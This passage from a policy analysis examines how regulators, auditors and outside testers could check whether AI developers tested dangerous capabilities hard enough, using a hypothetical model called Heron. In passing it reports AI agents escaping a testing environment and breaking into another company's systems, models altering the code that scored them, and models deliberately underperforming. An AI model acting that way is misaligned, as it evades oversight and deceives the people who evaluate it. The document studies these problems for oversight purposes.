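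The verifier would assess whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, as well as checking compliance. The bill defines adequate as keeping a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk. It's hard to see how a competent verifier could judge this without asking how hard the developer tested Heron, but the bill doesn't require it to ask or to run capability tests. The Commerce Department could fill this gap when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments. Applicants for a licence would have to submit their proposed methods, and the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. That rule is sensible because elicitation techniques improve within months.

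A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive an unredacted copy of any document a developer publishes with redactions. She could also demand the verifier's full reports and supporting materials, which the developer and the verifier would both have to keep for at least five years. She could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" the verifier's earlier findings. The clause doesn't plainly entitle her to have the developer's own tests rerun, but she would have a strong argument for it if the verifier had relied on those tests.

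Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each further day a violation continued would count as a new one. A developer that refused to hand over its records for a month could owe about $30 million.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, including disclosure of test results and methods. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. New York's office might then be unable to use its rulemaking power to ask about elicitation, and the clause could also block Californian audit standards. Losing the states' summaries would matter little if federal officials could see the records behind them. The main risk is that the federal government displaces the states and then writes weak rules.

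### Europe asks how the model was elicited

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of under-elicitation, and to at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve.

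Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, usually by the time the model reaches the EU market. For each relevant evaluation, the report has to explain how the company ran and scored the test and how it tried to draw out the model's full capabilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company has to describe the access and resources it gave its testers. It also has to keep detailed documentation of its evaluations for ten years after the model reaches the market. The public may see only a summary.

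Five sample transcripts would be enough to expose Heron's developer, because each would show the bare prompt and the missing debugger. They would be much less likely to reveal a hidden success. If the model solved a task in 2% of attempts, five random transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of including a success. They also wouldn't show which better methods the developer tried and left out. Officials would have to ask for the full logs.

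Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce such requests. It can demand documents and information from a provider, whether or not the company signed the code. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can get access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission could therefore test for itself how Heron behaves when given a debugger.

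The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also applies to developers that give misleading answers or refuse to give access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, while a $1 million penalty in California would be less than 0.01% of turnover.

### Little use so far

SB 53 is the only one of the American laws on developers already in force. It did not require anyone to report the year's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes this to the law's narrow definition of critical safety incidents, which centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.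 The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt, so it might have covered the breach.

Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These terms were negotiated because SB 53 gave no state official a right to the records.

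California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due in January 2027, and it will contain only anonymised totals. The Commission has had its powers for only two months, so we can't yet tell how hard it will press a developer about a reassuring score.

### The duties compared

| Law | Publish | Give to an authority | Keep | Outside check | Elicitation by name? | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
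|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; summaries of assessments and results | Summaries on internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Redacted information, 5 years | None required | No | $1M per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Summaries on internal use, to the Department of Financial Services | Redacted information, 5 years | None required | No | $1M, then $3M | January 2027 |
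| Illinois SB 315 | Framework; summaries; audit results | Incident reports, to the emergency agency and Attorney General | Audit results | Yearly compliance audit | None reported | $1M, then $3M | 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Standards and a registry for evaluators | None reported | None reported | Signed September 2026 |
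| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework; assessments and results; redacted audit reports | Unredacted documents; verifier's evidence on request | Verifier's reports and evidence, 5 years; audit report, deployment plus 5 years | Yearly audit; ongoing assessment of the largest developers | No | $1M per violation per day | Not yet law |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary where needed | Report on methods and elicitation, with samples; more on request | Evaluation documentation, 10 years | Commission may test the model itself | Yes, in the code | 3% of turnover or €15M | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

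## The case for having outsiders repeat the tests and try to beat them

A regulator who can demand every record of a test still sees only what the developer tried. The logs of Heron's two-day test would not show what the model could have done with a debugger. Someone has to give the model a debugger and run the test again to find out.

Supporters of outside testing consider it the most direct check available. If another team gets a clearly higher score from the same model on the same tasks, the developer under-elicited the model, however many staff hours and scaffolds it reported. Nobody has to trust the developer's report, because the outside team can produce the working exploit. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines ask testers to declare that they don't expect another team to improve much on their score, and ideally another team then tries. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and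 had not yet run a full evaluation by them, but a declaration that someone else can prove wrong is more useful than "we tested extensively". A developer that expects a challenge also has a reason to test more thoroughly beforehand.

### Repeating a test and trying to beat it

In a reproduction, outsiders repeat the developer's test with the same prompts, scaffold, budget and scoring to see whether they get the same result. In re-elicitation, they try to beat the score with their own methods. For the two-day test on Heron, outsiders would use the same bare prompt in a reproduction and add the debugger in re-elicitation.

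The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside work into three kinds by function. Confirmation examines the developer's assessment by rerunning tests, reviewing methods or checking whether the results support the conclusions. Robustness work applies different methods to the same safety claim, using tests the outsiders design or attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks, and isn't usually meant to check its work. Reproduction is a form of confirmation, and re-elicitation is a form of robustness work.

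The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a capability threshold, and that models near or past one might also benefit from robustness work. This saves scarce testers' time, but Heron's developer would qualify for the lighter check because it had tested so little. A regulator could avoid this problem if it chose models for re-elicitation by general ability or at random, rather than by the developer's own scores for dangerous abilities.

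### How outsiders would run the comparison

Outsiders begin both procedures by specifying the model version and the tasks. They need the version that produced the published score, because a later one may be stronger. They also have to check that the model works properly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that compression or faulty settings can degrade a model without anyone noticing. The Network tells evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

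The developer then supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. For a reproduction, this must be the version the developer tested. For re-elicitation, outsiders also need to be able to fine-tune the model if the attacker they have in mind could.

Outsiders need the developer's scaffold, prompts, settings and scoring code before they can start a reproduction. They can start re-elicitation without these, although the developer's advice may save them weeks of work.

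The outsiders set a budget before they begin. For a reproduction, they copy the developer's limits on tokens and attempts. For re-elicitation, the budget should match the resources of the attacker the developer claims to have imitated. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testers who stand in for a user trying to adapt a model to a dangerous task. If Heron's developer promised to match a small criminal group and the outsiders spend $10 million, a higher score would not show that the developer broke its promise.

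In re-elicitation, outsiders do most of the work before the final run. They try the model on practice tasks, find out why it fails, change the set-up and try again. METR distinguishes spurious failures, which are easy to fix, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions, from real failures, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Testers should correct spurious failures even when they appear in the final run. They try to reduce real failures during practice, but count any that remain against the final score.

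The practice tasks must be separate from the scored ones, or the outsiders may tune their set-up to the quirks of the test and overstate the model's ability. The Network ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for scoring. On a test of 100 tasks, that leaves at most 30 for the comparison, which is often too few to distinguish a real gap from chance. Ideally, the developer would supply extra practice tasks so that both teams could be scored on all 100.

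After the final run, the outsiders read the transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which models found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs or altered the code that scored them. A higher score obtained in these ways is not evidence of hacking ability. Other models refused a task or stopped without explanation, and the scoring counted both as failures. The outsiders should review the developer's transcripts in the same way, because otherwise they might strike out their own doubtful successes and leave the developer's in place.

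They can then compare the results task by task. Totals alone would hide whether the two teams solved the same tasks.

### What agreement and disagreement show

If outsiders score higher than the developer did, that refutes the developer's claim that it tested the model hard enough, as long as the successes are genuine and the outsiders stayed within the budget. But if they used a technique published after the developer's test, the old score is out of date, and the developer may still have done all that anyone could have expected at the time.

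An equal score from outsiders gives limited support to the developer's result. If the outsiders are skilled and worked independently, it suggests that no easy improvements were left. But both teams may have overlooked the same tool or relied on the same faulty scoring. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Outsiders who reran those tasks with the same scoring code would have reproduced the error and confirmed the wrong result.

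If outsiders get a lower score than the developer, they may have used weaker methods. METR recommends that testers first try their whole procedure on a familiar reference model and check that the score is about right. If they get the expected score on that model but a much lower score than the developer on the new one, general incompetence is a less likely explanation, though their methods may still suit the new model badly. The developer's score could also be too high because its model cheated, which the transcripts may show. Tasks the model completed legitimately for the developer still count, even if the outsiders couldn't reproduce those results.

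When a reproduction gives a different result, the cause may be a bug in either test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had its American, British and Singaporean members test the open model Llama 3.1 405B on grade-school mathematics. All three gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet the American score was 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The institutes could not have told from the scores alone whether a bug caused the gap. They shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

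On a reading test, the three institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. Its scores ranged from 73.3 with the British set-up to 82.7 with the American one. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompts. An outsider who only reproduced the British set-up would have confirmed the 73.3 without finding out that the model could do much better.

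A successful reproduction shows that the test, run as described, gives roughly the published result, but it doesn't show whether the developer left out a run in which the model did better.

### A comparison on the same 100 tasks

Suppose Heron's developer reports that the model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and an outside team gets it to solve 45 of the same 100. In the outsiders' tests, Heron solved 20 tasks that it had failed in the developer's tests, and failed 5 that it had solved there.

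| | Outsiders solved | Outsiders failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer solved | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Developer failed | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Models vary from run to run, so some of this difference could be luck. The 75 tasks on which the teams got the same result don't help to decide which set-up was better. On the other 25, if the set-ups were equally good, each team would be as likely as the other to be the one that succeeded, as in a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, is

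p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.004,

where C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 25. Luck alone would produce such a split about once in 250 comparisons.

If the outsiders had instead solved 45 of a different 100 tasks, the evidence would be much weaker. The usual exact test for two separate groups gives a p of about 0.04, but it assumes both sets of tasks were drawn at random from the same pool. If the outsiders' tasks were somewhat easier, that alone could explain the gap, and no one could tell from the totals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, warns against ranking models whose confidence intervals overlap. The 95% intervals for 30 and 45 out of 100 do overlap, at roughly 22–40% and 36–55%. That caution would be sensible if the tasks were different, but when both teams attempt the same tasks,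 neither can have had an easier set.

The outsiders may have done better because they had a better scaffold, or because they made 20 attempts at each task where the developer made one. The low p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but running the developer's scaffold with 20 attempts would. Either could count as under-elicitation if a real attacker could do the same.

Together, the two teams solved 50 tasks, more than either solved alone. The outsiders also under-elicited Heron, since they missed five tasks it can do. So even a successful challenge gives only a new lower bound on a model's capability.

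### Whether outsiders can match the developer's knowledge

The main objection is that outsiders know the model less well than the people who built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outsiders usually have a fraction of a developer's computing power, staff and specialised tools. Experience with other models is of limited help. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* acknowledges that current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

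OpenAI has used a version of this objection to justify asking outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating its tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, it tested whether an attacker could fine-tune them to a High level of biological or cyber ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That is a fair reason not to expect a small non-profit to rerun the training, but outsiders could still choose different training data or settings and have the developer run the experiment.

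For most tests, developers can narrow the gap by sharing what they know. The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff most experienced in evaluating the model. It wants to learn which elicitation techniques work and to see the company's internal results, so it can calibrate its own. It also asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, control over the safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune.

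To help protect its independence, the Institute writes down and reviews its tasks, scoring, elicitation guidelines and a draft report before it gets access to a model. It leaves the final prompts and tool settings open so that it can adapt them to the model. Under its protocol, researchers start from a baseline, run a pilot, fix glaring failures, and report which techniques worked and which did not. The Institute also keeps its claims modest, and in 2024 it considered the science too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

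Developers' cooperation with outside testers is largely voluntary. OpenAI says it has given them selected results and versions of its models with fewer safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework does not explicitly commit to having its evaluations routinely replicated.

Guidance from the developer also makes outsiders less independent. A team that starts with the developer's scaffold and a list of what worked will probably try variations on it, and may stop once it matches the internal score. It can then miss what the developer missed and report the matching score as confirmation. But this weakens the evidence only when the outsiders fail to beat the developer's score. If they beat it, they have shown that the developer under-elicited the model, even if they used the developer's own scaffold.

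Outsiders with enough time should begin with their own methods, without seeing the developer's internal scores, and record the result before accepting any help. If the developer's guidance then raises their score from 30 to 45, their own methods were too weak for a low score to be reassuring. If the guidance adds nothing and their score matches the developer's, two separate searches have reached the same result, which is about as strong as evidence from agreement gets. A team with only a week may have to skip the independent attempt. It should take the guidance, because a low score would mean little without it, and spend the remaining days on methods not on the developer's list.

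## The case for auditing capability tests as accountants audit estimates

Outsiders who try to beat a developer's score have to stop at some point and can never show that no better method exists. Supporters of auditing reply that accountants have long worked with this kind of uncertainty. A bank's accounts include an allowance for loans that borrowers won't repay. Nobody knows the true figure when the bank publishes its accounts. Its managers choose the method, data and assumptions behind the allowance, and a low allowance makes the bank look more profitable. Auditors still give an opinion on the accounts every year.

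Like a bank setting its allowance for loan losses, an AI developer makes the choices behind its capability score and benefits when the figure is low. If auditors can judge whether the bank reached its figure reasonably, they may be able to judge whether the developer did, without knowing the most the model could ever do.

### What an audit opinion promises

Accountants use a general standard, ISAE 3000, to check claims other than financial accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international text, defines two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and states only whether anything suggested that the claim was materially wrong.

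An auditor giving reasonable assurance about capability tests might write, "In our opinion, the developer's elicitation met the stated standard." An auditor giving limited assurance would write, "We saw nothing to suggest that the elicitation fell short of the standard." Readers can easily mistake the second statement for the first, but the auditor may have seen no problems because they examined little evidence.

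Either opinion requires criteria for judging the claim. A misstatement is a difference, deliberate or accidental, between the claim and a proper evaluation by those criteria. Omissions count, so a developer that left out its best run would have misstated its results even if every published number was correct. Auditors can judge whether a report is faithful just by comparing it with what happened, but they need a standard for how much effort is enough before they can judge whether the developer's effort was adequate.

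Accountants also distinguish the quantity of evidence from its quality, so a thousand transcripts from one bare prompt would still be weak evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on estimates, *ISA 540 (Revised)*, forbids auditors from designing their work in a way that favours supporting evidence or excludes contrary evidence. Heron's auditors would have to confirm the reported runs and also look for runs in which the model did better than the developer reported.

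An auditor who lacks hacking skills could hire a specialist who has them, as auditors already do for difficult valuations. Under ISA 620, the international standard on using experts, the auditor would still be solely responsible for the opinion. Under ISA 230, the standard on documentation, auditors must keep a file from which an experienced auditor new to the job could understand what they did and concluded. For Heron, the file would show which logs the auditors sampled, which scaffolds they tried and why they accepted the developer's budget.

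When auditors can't get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be sufficient, ISAE 3000 requires them to decline to give any conclusion, or to withdraw where the law allows it. If a developer refuses to share the full logs, its auditor can follow this established rule instead of giving vague approval.

### Three ways to test an estimate

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2501*, auditors can check an estimate in one or more of three ways: they can test the company's process for making it, develop their own figure, or examine later events. They need more evidence as the risk of misstatement rises. The international standard allows the same three approaches, and each has a counterpart in elicitation.

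When auditors test a company's process for making an estimate, they evaluate its methods, data and significant assumptions. The equivalent for capability tests is a methodology review. In Heron's case, the methods are the prompts, the scaffold and any fine-tuning the developer chose. If different methods give very different results, auditors must find out why the company chose the one it used. Under the same rule, a developer that tried five scaffolds and reported the results from the weakest would have to explain its choice.

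Auditors must check that a company's data are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them accurate and complete. In a capability test, the data are the test runs. For Heron, auditors could compare the reported runs with records of computing use.

The developer's assumptions may need the most attention. The PCAOB tells auditors to look for assumptions that can greatly affect the result when changed slightly, such as the assumed number of attempts. Auditors also look for assumptions that are open to bias or depend on the company's intentions and abilities. Suppose Heron's developer skipped fine-tuning because it planned to keep the weights private. Its auditors should ask whether it has kept such promises before and whether its security could prevent their theft.

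Auditors also have to look for bias across estimates taken together. A developer might choose ten attempts instead of twenty, a lower token limit and a stricter scoring rule. It could defend each choice, but all three lower the score.

Developing an independent figure corresponds to re-elicitation. The auditors rely at least partly on their own methods, data and assumptions. They have to test any they borrow from the company, so a team that starts with the developer's scaffold must check it for faults. The figure can be a range, but only if the evidence supports the range and every outcome in it is reasonable. Otherwise, auditors could make the range so wide that almost any reported score would fit.

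In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, the regulator's staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Outside testers run the same risk if they see the developer's score first.

Later events count as evidence about a company's accounting estimate only to the extent that they reflect conditions when the company made it. The equivalent for an AI model is the abilities that people find after release. If a user gets Heron to write exploits by adding an ordinary debugger, the developer missed an ability that it could have found. A discovery that depends on a newer technique is weaker evidence that the testing fell short.

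When outsiders get higher scores from a model than its developer did, they usually do so too late for an audit that ends before release, but their results can help auditors judge the developer's next model. The PCAOB already requires financial auditors to compare a company's assumptions with its past experience. If outsiders beat a developer's last three pre-release scores by ten points each, the developer's auditors have good reason to doubt that the fourth score is close to the best the model can achieve.

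### A score of 31% and a threshold of 50%

Suppose Heron's developer reports a score of 31% on a set of hacking tasks. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 50%, and the developer claims to have matched the resources of a small criminal group. The auditors find weaknesses in the developer's process, so they run the tests themselves on the same budget. Their best set-up solves 38% of the tasks. They have no time to fine-tune the model, but from experience with similar models they expect fine-tuning would add at most nine percentage points. Their range is therefore 38–47%.

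When a company's estimate falls outside a well-supported range, American auditors treat the difference between it and the nearest reasonable figure as a misstatement. Here the misstatement is 7 points. The developer should correct the score, but its conclusion still holds because the whole range is below 50%. However, the margin below 50% shrinks from 19 points to between 3 and 12. If the framework also included a five-point safety margin, so that the developer had to act at 45%, the auditors could no longer confirm that the model was below the threshold.

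Now suppose the auditors' best set-up solves 45% of the tasks and they expect fine-tuning to add up to 13 points, which gives a range of 45–58%. The misstatement is at least 14 points, and the range includes the 50% threshold. Nobody has yet seen Heron score 50%, but the auditors can't support the developer's claim that it is below the threshold. They should say so in their opinion, and a cautious developer would add the safeguards or pay for the fine-tuning test.

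The accounting rule would give a bad result if the developer had reported 46%. That figure is inside the second range, so a financial auditor would normally accept it as reasonable. But an attacker will use whichever set-up works best, so the top of the range matters most for safety. An auditor's opinion on elicitation should therefore cover both the reported score and the claim that the model is below the threshold.

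The auditors can show the transcripts behind the low end of the range, 45%, but the high end, 58%, is a forecast based on other models. Such a forecast can support an opinion about what an attacker with stated resources could achieve, but it can't establish the limit of the model's capabilities.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, adapts accountants' levels of confidence to AI companies. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditors rely less on what the company tells them. The levels cover a company's whole approach to safety and security, but the opinions in the table apply them to elicitation. The wording of those opinions is illustrative.

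| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | Possible opinion on elicitation | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several model versions and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | "We saw no sign of weak testing in the material we received." | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, removal of safeguards, staff interviews | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | "The tests we sampled ran as described and met the stated standard." | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
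| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The developer reported all major relevant work, and its effort met the standard." | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has used an entirely new way to evade the checks | "We would reach the same conclusion even if the developer had tried to deceive us." | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

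An AAL-1 audit provides little evidence about elicitation. Brundage and colleagues say it can't detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. In their sample conclusion, three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Auditors might reach that conclusion because they made the same shallow attempts as the developer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit.

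An auditor's opinion on elicitation starts to be useful at AAL-2. The auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, try extensively to misuse the model themselves, and investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming. They can also catch a company that reports only its favourable results, at least in the areas they examine. But they choose their sample from the records the company shows them, so they may miss a run it concealed.

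AAL-3 auditors would track the company's use of computing power, so a large unreported training run should leave a gap in the accounts. But a capability test uses far less computing power than a major training run, and a few hundred attempts might not show up. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect even relatively small hidden jobs only at AAL-4.

The higher levels protect mainly against deception. An honest developer can still miss the best elicitation method, and so can auditors with full access to its records. More time and access should help the auditors find it, but a regulator who wants to know whether the testing effort was adequate should ask how much elicitation the auditors did themselves, as well as which level they claim.

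The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For a model close to a capability threshold, AAL-1 is too weak to establish whether the developer tested hard enough. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois's audit law, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue, so cost is a poor reason for the largest developers to refuse.

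### Accountants have rules for what an estimate should represent

A financial auditor can compare an estimate with the accounting rules the company must follow. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same 20 attempts per task were enough, without either of them breaking a rule.

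The proposal calls for developers, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to write such criteria, drawing on laws, technical standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments. The goals would stay fixed while the detailed practices changed with the technology. The proposal also calls for measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would be useful because an audit opinion means little if it depends mostly on which auditor the company hired.

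Detailed criteria can also encourage box-ticking, so auditors would still need to judge whether the methods a developer lists really differ. It is an open question whether anyone can write a workable standard for adequate effort. Without one, auditors can say more about whether a report accurately describes the testing than about whether the testing was adequate.

In the meantime, many outside reviews might be better described as agreed-upon procedures, in which an accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. ISAE 3000 does not count this as assurance. "We reran twelve tests and every score was within two points of the developer's" sounds less impressive than an audit opinion, but it doesn't suggest that anyone has judged the testing adequate.

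Accountants also get better feedback. Borrowers eventually repay their loans or fail to, so a bank's auditors can learn which methods gave good estimates. In elicitation, a later success can show that a score was too low, but a year without one doesn't show that the score was right, since perhaps nobody tried hard. Auditors of capability tests could therefore use poor methods for years without finding out.

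### The client pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may therefore hesitate to upset a valuable client. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The consulting also meant Andersen was auditing work it had helped design. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

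An AI evaluator could face the same conflict if a developer paid it to design a scaffold and later hired it to judge whether the scaffold was good enough. After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced some conflicts between consulting and auditing in the United States, but auditors still depended on their clients for income. Brundage and colleagues propose separating auditing from consulting, forbidding lead auditors to hold shares in the company they audit, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between the two.

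Rules on auditor independence are harder to apply in an industry with few companies. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees commonly raises doubts about the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for five AI developers that paid it equally would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to bring each one's share below 15%.

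Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be paid in ways that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit, such as by insurers, through a fund run by regulators or through a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, because evidence on how well they work is limited. Koivula and Tlaie favour a common fund that would both select and pay the assessors. Who selects the auditor matters as much as who pays, because an auditor whom the developer can replace still has a reason to please it.

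### Auditing the auditors

Even with detailed rules, accountants find estimates difficult to audit. The PCAOB acknowledged this when explaining why it revised its standard, and Compliance Week reported that inspectors commonly criticised major firms' work on estimates. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, approved the revision in 2019. The international board, the IAASB, is also reviewing its own revised standard and sought views on its impact through a public survey in *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026).

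According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found that auditors pay too little attention to detail and habitually tick boxes, which can miss deeper problems. Financial audits also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The public often believes that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A similar misunderstanding about AI could be dangerous if people took "the auditor found the elicitation adequate" to mean that the model lacked the ability.

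This record is a better argument against expecting too much from audits than against having them. Inspectors can find careless work because auditors have to keep files that others can examine. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar inspector for AI, a non-profit body whose standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors and examine their work, and could fine them or withdraw their credentials. Its board would include many members from outside both AI and auditing, to make the body harder for the industry to control.

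An inspector could discover from the file that an auditor had approved Heron's two-day test without noticing the missing debugger. But if the auditor had tried hard and still missed an ability, the file might look fine. To find the mistake, the inspector would need another team to repeat the audit with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as one method of inspection.

The second team would have to come from a small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. They propose training academic researchers as auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations. An accounting firm could then manage the evidence and the audit file while an outside hacker tested the model. That would make better use of the available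 experts, but developers, auditors and inspectors would all compete for hacking skills that accounting firms can't supply.

Repeating an audit also depends on what the developer has kept. If it has deleted the test logs or the version of the model it tested, a second team can read the first auditor's file but can't run the same tests.

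## The case for preserving test records under seal

Two years after a release, an investigator looking into how the developer tested its model may find that the logs, the scaffold and the tested version no longer exist. The American laws now in force let developers delete most of these records. Supporters of sealing want developers to record every run when the test happens and store the record in a form they couldn't change without detection. Nobody would read the contents until someone with authority opened them.

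Preserving test records under seal would take some pressure off testers and auditors in the weeks before release, when they have the least time. Investigators who open the records later could spend months on them, and would by then know which attacks people had carried out with the model. Trade secrets would also be safer, because most records would stay closed. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. If Heron's developer left a run with working exploits out of its report, a complete sealed log would still contain that run. Staff tempted to leave it out would know that someone might read about it one day. This deterrent effect is predicted rather than measured, but people tend to behave more carefully when they expect an inspection.

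### What an investigator would need

Suppose that two years after Heron's release, criminals use it to break into a hospital. Investigators want to know whether the developer's tests should have revealed the risk.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the version tested, including any low-refusal or fine-tuned copies | What Heron could have done with better tools |
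| Scaffold code, prompts and settings | Whether it had a debugger, web access or a notes file |
| Tasks and answer keys | Whether tasks were broken or too easy |
| Full transcripts | Why attempts failed |
| Scoring code | Whether it counted real successes as failures |
| Token limits, number of attempts and staff hours | How much effort the developer made |
| Fine-tuning data and training settings | Whether the training could have worked |
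| Abandoned runs, with the reason for stopping | Whether the developer dropped a set-up that did better |
| Versions of all supporting software | How to run the test again |

Records of abandoned runs are the most likely to go missing. Engineers routinely delete crashed or half-finished runs, so a missing record proves little unless the developer had a duty to keep it.

Storage is a minor problem. If Heron made 1,000 attempts of 5 million tokens each, at roughly four bytes per token, the transcripts would fill about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes.

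### Who holds the records and what opens them

If the developer keeps all the records itself, outsiders can detect a changed file (by a method explained below), but the developer can still lose files. Escrow means placing the records with a third party, such as a government AI institute. The developer could sensibly put the encrypted transcripts, code and prompts in escrow, keep the weights on its own servers, and give an outside party only a digital fingerprint of the weights. If it later couldn't produce matching weights, it would have to explain why.

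In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They warn that this may be politically difficult, because developers would give up some control, and that both sides would have to trust the intermediary. An escrow holder requires less trust if it keeps the encrypted files and a regulator keeps the key, because neither can read the records alone.

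An incident like the hospital attack is the obvious reason to open sealed records. Regulators should also be able to order an opening when they have other grounds, such as a report from an employee or an outside team's score that clearly beats the developer's. If records were unsealed only after incidents, nobody would examine a weak test until it had contributed to harm.

Auditing a random sample of the records would do the most to deter developers from hiding test runs. If a developer hides a run in each of five tests, auditors who open one test in ten have a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of opening at least one of those five. The auditors should draw the sample after the records are sealed, so that the developer can't prepare the chosen tests more carefully. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes similar random checks for commercial AI services, with auditors who pose as ordinary users. Under that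 scheme, the provider may delete its stored data after a set time if nobody asks for an audit. But test records would have to be kept for years, since people may take that long to find an ability that the developer missed.

### How a hash fixes a log without revealing it

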